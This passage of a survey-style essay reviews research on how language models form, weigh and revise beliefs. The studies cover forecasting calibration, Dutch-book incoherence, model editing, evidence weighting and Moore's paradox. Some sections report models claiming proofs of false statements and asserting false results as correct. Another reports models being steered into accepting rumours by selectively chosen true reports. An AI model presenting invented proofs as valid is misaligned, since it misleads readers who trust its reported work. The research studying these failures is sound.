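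A calibrated agent is still calibrated on the conjectures it rates above 50%, so the model's overconfidence can't be explained by its having chosen its own problems. The request may have contributed, since the model had to find a hundred such conjectures and may have inflated some probabilities to do so. The nine successes were not independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. They are therefore weaker evidence that the model can rank conjectures than nine independent successes would be.

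Khaitan and colleagues asked the model how likely it was to resolve each conjecture, not how likely the conjecture was to be true. A proof and a counterexample both counted as success, so the model could have been 90% confident of resolving a conjecture with no idea whether it was true. Its forecasts still involved logical uncertainty, because whether a program will find a proof depends partly on what it computes.

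Nobody appears to have published the more direct test, in which a model states how probable it is that each open conjecture is true and researchers later score the answers. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) assembled 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and language models resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per attempt. It would be feasible to collect a model's probabilities for such a list in advance and score the conjectures that are later settled. These would mostly be the easier ones, so a model could do well on them and still be badly calibrated about the rest.

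### Proofs of false theorems

A model that tries to settle a conjecture may also produce a faulty proof and present it as correct. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured how often this happens when the statement is false. They had a language model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false statements. For example, one problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined the results, which left 504 false statements.

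Petrov and colleagues asked ten models to prove false statements. GPT-5 did best but still claimed to prove 29% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. Another language model classified the responses and agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample of 250.

We can use these figures to estimate how much a claimed proof is worth to a reader who does not check it. Suppose half of the statements are true, and suppose, generously, that GPT-5 claims to prove every true one. After GPT-5 claims a proof,

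P(true | claimed proof) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29) ≈ 0.78

A reader should be at most 78% confident in an unchecked proof. This supports treating proofs as fallible evidence, and it would be reckless to add a model's unchecked theorems to a belief set closed under deduction.

At least some models make these mistakes more often on harder problems. Among the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it could not. Petrov and colleagues report the same pattern for every model, but the two rates for GPT-OSS-120B were nearly equal, at 42.4% and 43.2%.

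A request to prove a statement is evidence that the statement is true, because people who set exercises usually choose true statements. A model could therefore reasonably start out inclined to believe the hexagon claim. Its mistake was to invent a proof instead of reporting that it could not find one. The experiment does not distinguish a model that accepts the false statement from one that only does what the user asked.

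*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that expert graders found a stranger mistake in answers to university-level problems. The model o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute a false statement in abstract algebra, but it did not detect the contradiction and asserted that the statement was correct. GPT-5 Pro correctly identified another statement as false, this one about the networks of least total weight that connect a set of points, but then claimed to prove a different false statement. The algebra mistake resembles that of the agent with the water tank, whose beliefs conflicted although it never drew the conclusion that would have exposed the conflict. A policy for choosing which belief to give up would not have helped o3-deep-research, because it had not detected a conflict.

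*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, but that models still frequently claim to prove false statements. The paper's tests include 87 false statements based on recent research papers.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model can be coherent but badly calibrated, or the reverse, so coherence needs a separate test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes early tests of this kind, such as whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about 1. Andrews and Sarkar instead calculate the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a whole set of stated probabilities (*Dutch Books for Language Models*, 2026).

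Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to its falling in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. A bookmaker who stakes a third of a dollar on each range and a third against the two combined makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens. The smallest equal adjustment to all three probabilities that would make them coherent is also about 0.011.

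Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events concerning the next day's share returns, and repeated this on 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The profit rose when they added questions that linked two shares or several days, and varying irrelevant details in the questions could make it ten times as large. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a heuristic estimator to ignore irrelevant arguments, and these models fail a simpler version of that requirement.

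Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, so a model answering about one range could not see its answers about the others. A person asked 14 such questions on different days, without notes, might do no better. The test is therefore evidence against treating a model's separate answers as a single probability distribution. It is weaker evidence that a model would violate a logical relation between answers it could see together. Although the relations in the test are elementary, the results do not clearly show that the models fail Hacking's lenient standard, which requires coherence only among the relations an agent knows about.

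The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This gives some support to those who defend coherence, although a more capable model might be better at both for unrelated reasons. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, however inaccurate the forecast. They tested forecasts about shares, so their results do not show how incoherent the same models would be about mathematics. Testing that would also require deciding which theorems the bookmaker can rely on.

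### Editing a model's facts

Model editing was an early attempt to put belief revision into practice. Researchers alter a trained language model's internal numbers, or weights, so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt. If a singer releases an album, for example, an edit should change the model's answer to "What is her latest album?" and any answers that depend on it, without changing others.

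Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is belief revision under another name and that it inherits the unsolved problems of the older subject. They list twelve problems, in three groups:

- Five concern the aim. The right response to a new fact depends on the model's background beliefs. The fact may leave many possibilities open. People want to be able to make any edit, including ones whose consequences nobody can work out, such as that the moon is made of cheese. The new fact arrives without a source or context. And keeping beliefs coherent takes computation that an agent could spend on its goals.
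- Three concern testing. It is hard to say how much one fact should change the probability of another. Many of the facts in existing tests are vague. And a test of error correction must target mistakes that the particular model makes.
- Four concern whether there are beliefs to edit. A model may imitate many speakers with different beliefs. It may be more like a database than an agent. A little extra training need not trigger any way of updating that the model has learned. And it is unclear whether to edit the probabilities that a model states in words or those it gives to the next word.

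Several of these are familiar. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude on learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The agent with beliefs about John and Pedro likewise had several possible repairs. In AGM, a ranking of possible worlds would determine the answer, but nobody knows how to extract such a ranking from a language model.

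Hase and colleagues built an artificial test with definite right answers. They generated noisy sentences from facts in Wikidata, an online database, then trained a language model from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model on those sentences. They gave both models the same new fact, by editing the language model and conditioning the Bayesian one, and compared their probabilities for related facts.

The edited models' probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones because the edits did not carry over properly to related facts. In AGM's terms, an edit can satisfy the success postulate, since the model now gives the new answer, without satisfying closure. This is evidence against the editing methods of the time, but it does not favour Bayesian updating over AGM, since Hase and colleagues chose the Bayesian standard in advance. To apply that standard outside an artificial corpus, we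 would need to know which prior the model should have started from.

### A belief base outside the model

A designer can avoid editing weights by keeping the agent's beliefs in a separate store. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built such a store around Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. Each entry has a value, a confidence and a record of where it came from. When a user contradicts an entry, the program

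1. accepts the correction if its confidence in the entry is below 0.75;
2. otherwise accepts the correction only if a separate collection of documents supports it;
3. logs the decision either way.

This is a simple form of credibility-limited revision. In a test based on 60 invented facts, the program accepted 15% of false corrections to its stored beliefs, but only 44% of true ones. It also missed several of the targets that Cochinescu had set in advance.

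One reason for the poor results was the measure of confidence. When the program used the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answers, right answers tended to get lower confidence than wrong ones. Asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed worked better. This connects the two problems that models of limited deduction leave open, because how well a rule that protects confident beliefs works depends on how reliable the agent's confidence is.

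The store's design did guarantee that whenever the program reported having been wrong, its log contained the corresponding change. No one can inspect a model's weights for such a record. But the guarantee covered only whether a change had occurred, so the program could report a correction when it had replaced a true belief with a false one.

### Weighing experimental results

Language models also revise their answers without editing, when they read more text. Igoe, Grand and colleagues studied this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), using hypotheses from biology, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. A model reads up to sixteen results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from the real experiment that tested the hypothesis.

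Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. But their squared errors were not significantly lower than 0.25, the error from always answering 0.5. Their probabilities tended to be too low, which may have been partly a reasonable guess, since Igoe and colleagues had arranged for exactly half of the hypotheses to be true. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

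Igoe and colleagues measured the weight of each new result by how much it changed the odds, in decibans:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

A change of three decibans roughly doubles the odds, and a change of ten multiplies them by ten. On average, every model made larger changes than the true answers justified. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning first, was the worst, with changes about eight times too large. At that rate, a result that should double the odds would multiply them by about 200. After training on the benchmark, one version of Qwen3 made changes close to the right size.

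The tests also presented the same evidence at different positions in the prompt. The evidence consisted of results from published experiments, which do not become outdated as the prompt goes on, so shuffling them is a fair test and any effect of order is a fault. Among the trained versions, the one with the lowest squared error had the largest bias, about one deciban in favour of earlier evidence, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 56%. Letting a model write out its reasoning reduced the bias by about half a deciban.

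A model can therefore forecast well and still depend on the order of the evidence, so designers who want to rule this out have to test for it separately, just as theorists needed extra postulates for sequences of revisions. In another test, Igoe and colleagues compared the weight a model gave to a supporting and a refuting result together with the sum of the weights it gave to each alone. The average gap was 7.5 decibans for untrained Qwen3 without reasoning and less than one for two of the trained versions. This test is less decisive, because a rational agent should add the weights only if it thinks the two results are independent once it knows whether the hypothesis is true. Two experiments on the same cells might not be independent in this way.

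### The amount of evidence behind an answer

Two agents can give the same probability and respond differently to the next observation. Suppose we start with no idea how biased a coin is, treating every bias as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a probability of 0.5 that the next toss will be heads. If it does come up heads, the first probability rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the belief's content, and they call the number of observations the belief is worth its "weight".

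They tested nine open models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a full record of 64 tosses, and others only a summary of how many were heads. These are the same evidence, and for an ideal observer each is worth 64 observations. Li and colleagues then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far the old and new evidence each influenced the answer. If a is the influence of the old proportion of heads and S the influence of the new one, the old belief is worth

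w = 16 × a / S

observations. Across the models and two ways of asking, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 observations as a record, and between 9 and 151 as a summary. To see what this means, take a coin that has come up heads half the time, followed by twelve heads in the sixteen new tosses. An ideal observer's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. For an observer whose old evidence is worth only 9 tosses, it rises to about 0.65, and for one whose evidence is worth 151, to about 0.52.

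The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when three of the models reasoned first, writing out the counts and adding the new ones, the same evidence was worth 58 to 67 observations in either form. Li and colleagues infer that a model keeps no running count of its evidence and works out the weight again from whatever text it is given. Their evidence is mostly behavioural, and they leave open what the internal mechanism is.

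In a related experiment, researchers altered language models' internal activity so that each model gave the answer it would have given after a different record. In two small models, sixteen new observations largely undid the change, but a larger model of a different design kept it. A successful edit may therefore look the same as a well-supported belief until new evidence arrives.

These results support theories in which an agent stores more than its current beliefs. A ranking function records how firmly the agent holds each belief, which a belief set does not, and a truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief. An agent that replaces its old records with summaries to save space may keep its answers but lose track of how easily they should change. But coin tosses are an unusually simple case, because two numbers capture everything relevant in the record. Few real bodies of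 evidence can be summarized so briefly without losing something relevant, and the experiment does not show what an agent should keep when they can't.

### True reports that suggest a false conclusion

Selected true news reports can mislead language models, an informal counterpart to the theorem about steering an agent with selected proofs. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 1,090 rumours about six public events. They gave the models true reports chosen to suggest the rumours without establishing them. Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, often with high confidence.

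People also make this mistake. If a robot reads one report that a technician visited the pump in the morning and another that the pump failed in the evening, it may conclude that the technician damaged the pump, though this is in neither report. Checking each report would not reveal the error, because both are true.

Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five agents voted or when another model reviewed the agents' conclusions along with the reports. The agents had all read the same material, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

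Demski's result concerns an agent that conditions correctly on true theorems but ignores how someone chose them. The models in this experiment made a less subtle mistake: they treated a guess about how the reports were connected as if it were another report. A better model of the source might help, and so might a record of which conclusions the reports support. Hu and colleagues tried a program that checks whether any single report directly supports a claim, and its warnings raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

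A strict rule of this kind would also make an agent reject good inferences that need two reports. In artificial cases where the reports did establish the claim, models responded similarly, so how much a report influences a model is a poor guide to whether the report is good evidence. Because the researchers chose the reports to mislead, the acceptance rates do not estimate how often models go wrong with ordinary news.

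### Do language models have beliefs?

All of these experiments infer a model's beliefs from its outputs, but some philosophers doubt that a language model can assert anything. If they are right, a model's incoherent answers don't express incoherent beliefs, and it has no beliefs to revise.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the issue in *Assertion and Belief* using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents you as believing it. Zheng and colleagues gave twelve models 200 sentences of this form, all attributed to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense.

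Almost all the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. The models accepted the sentence more often when Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not asserting it. The increase averaged 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

A further test suggested that the models did not infer this from Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues described a speaker whose evidence shows that something is true but who believes it is false, and asked what she could say. The models answered that she would deny it, but when asked who might utter Moore's sentence, they included her. Some models named Moore in their written reasoning in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

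This is evidence about how models understand assertion, but it does not show that they lack beliefs, because the questions were about Robin and not the models' own commitments. A small child can believe that it is raining without seeing anything odd in Moore's sentence, and a philosopher may judge it by a rule she remembers from a lecture.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that a single underlying degree of belief predicts the outputs of strong models. However, the smaller models that Li and colleagues tested had at best a separate degree of belief for each way of asking. A model's prediction of the next toss could depend on a record that barely affected its stated estimate. If we say that such a model "believes" the coin is biased, we have to specify which of its answers we mean.

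Another reply is to define belief by behaviour. In Kaplan and Schubert's model, an agent believes a sentence if its ASK function returns yes for that sentence, however the agent works internally. A language model almost fits this definition, but ASK must return one answer for each state and sentence, and a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question or asks it again. We could fix the wording and remove the randomness, but the beliefs would then depend on the wording we chose.

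The objection matters more for revision than for confidence. If a model's stated probabilities are incoherent, someone who bets at them can face a guaranteed loss, whether or not the probabilities express beliefs. A theory of revision needs definite states of belief, because it describes how an agent should move from one to another. If a model has no stable state of belief, the theory may still apply to a separate store like Cochinescu's, where the designer can stipulate that the entries are the agent's beliefs.
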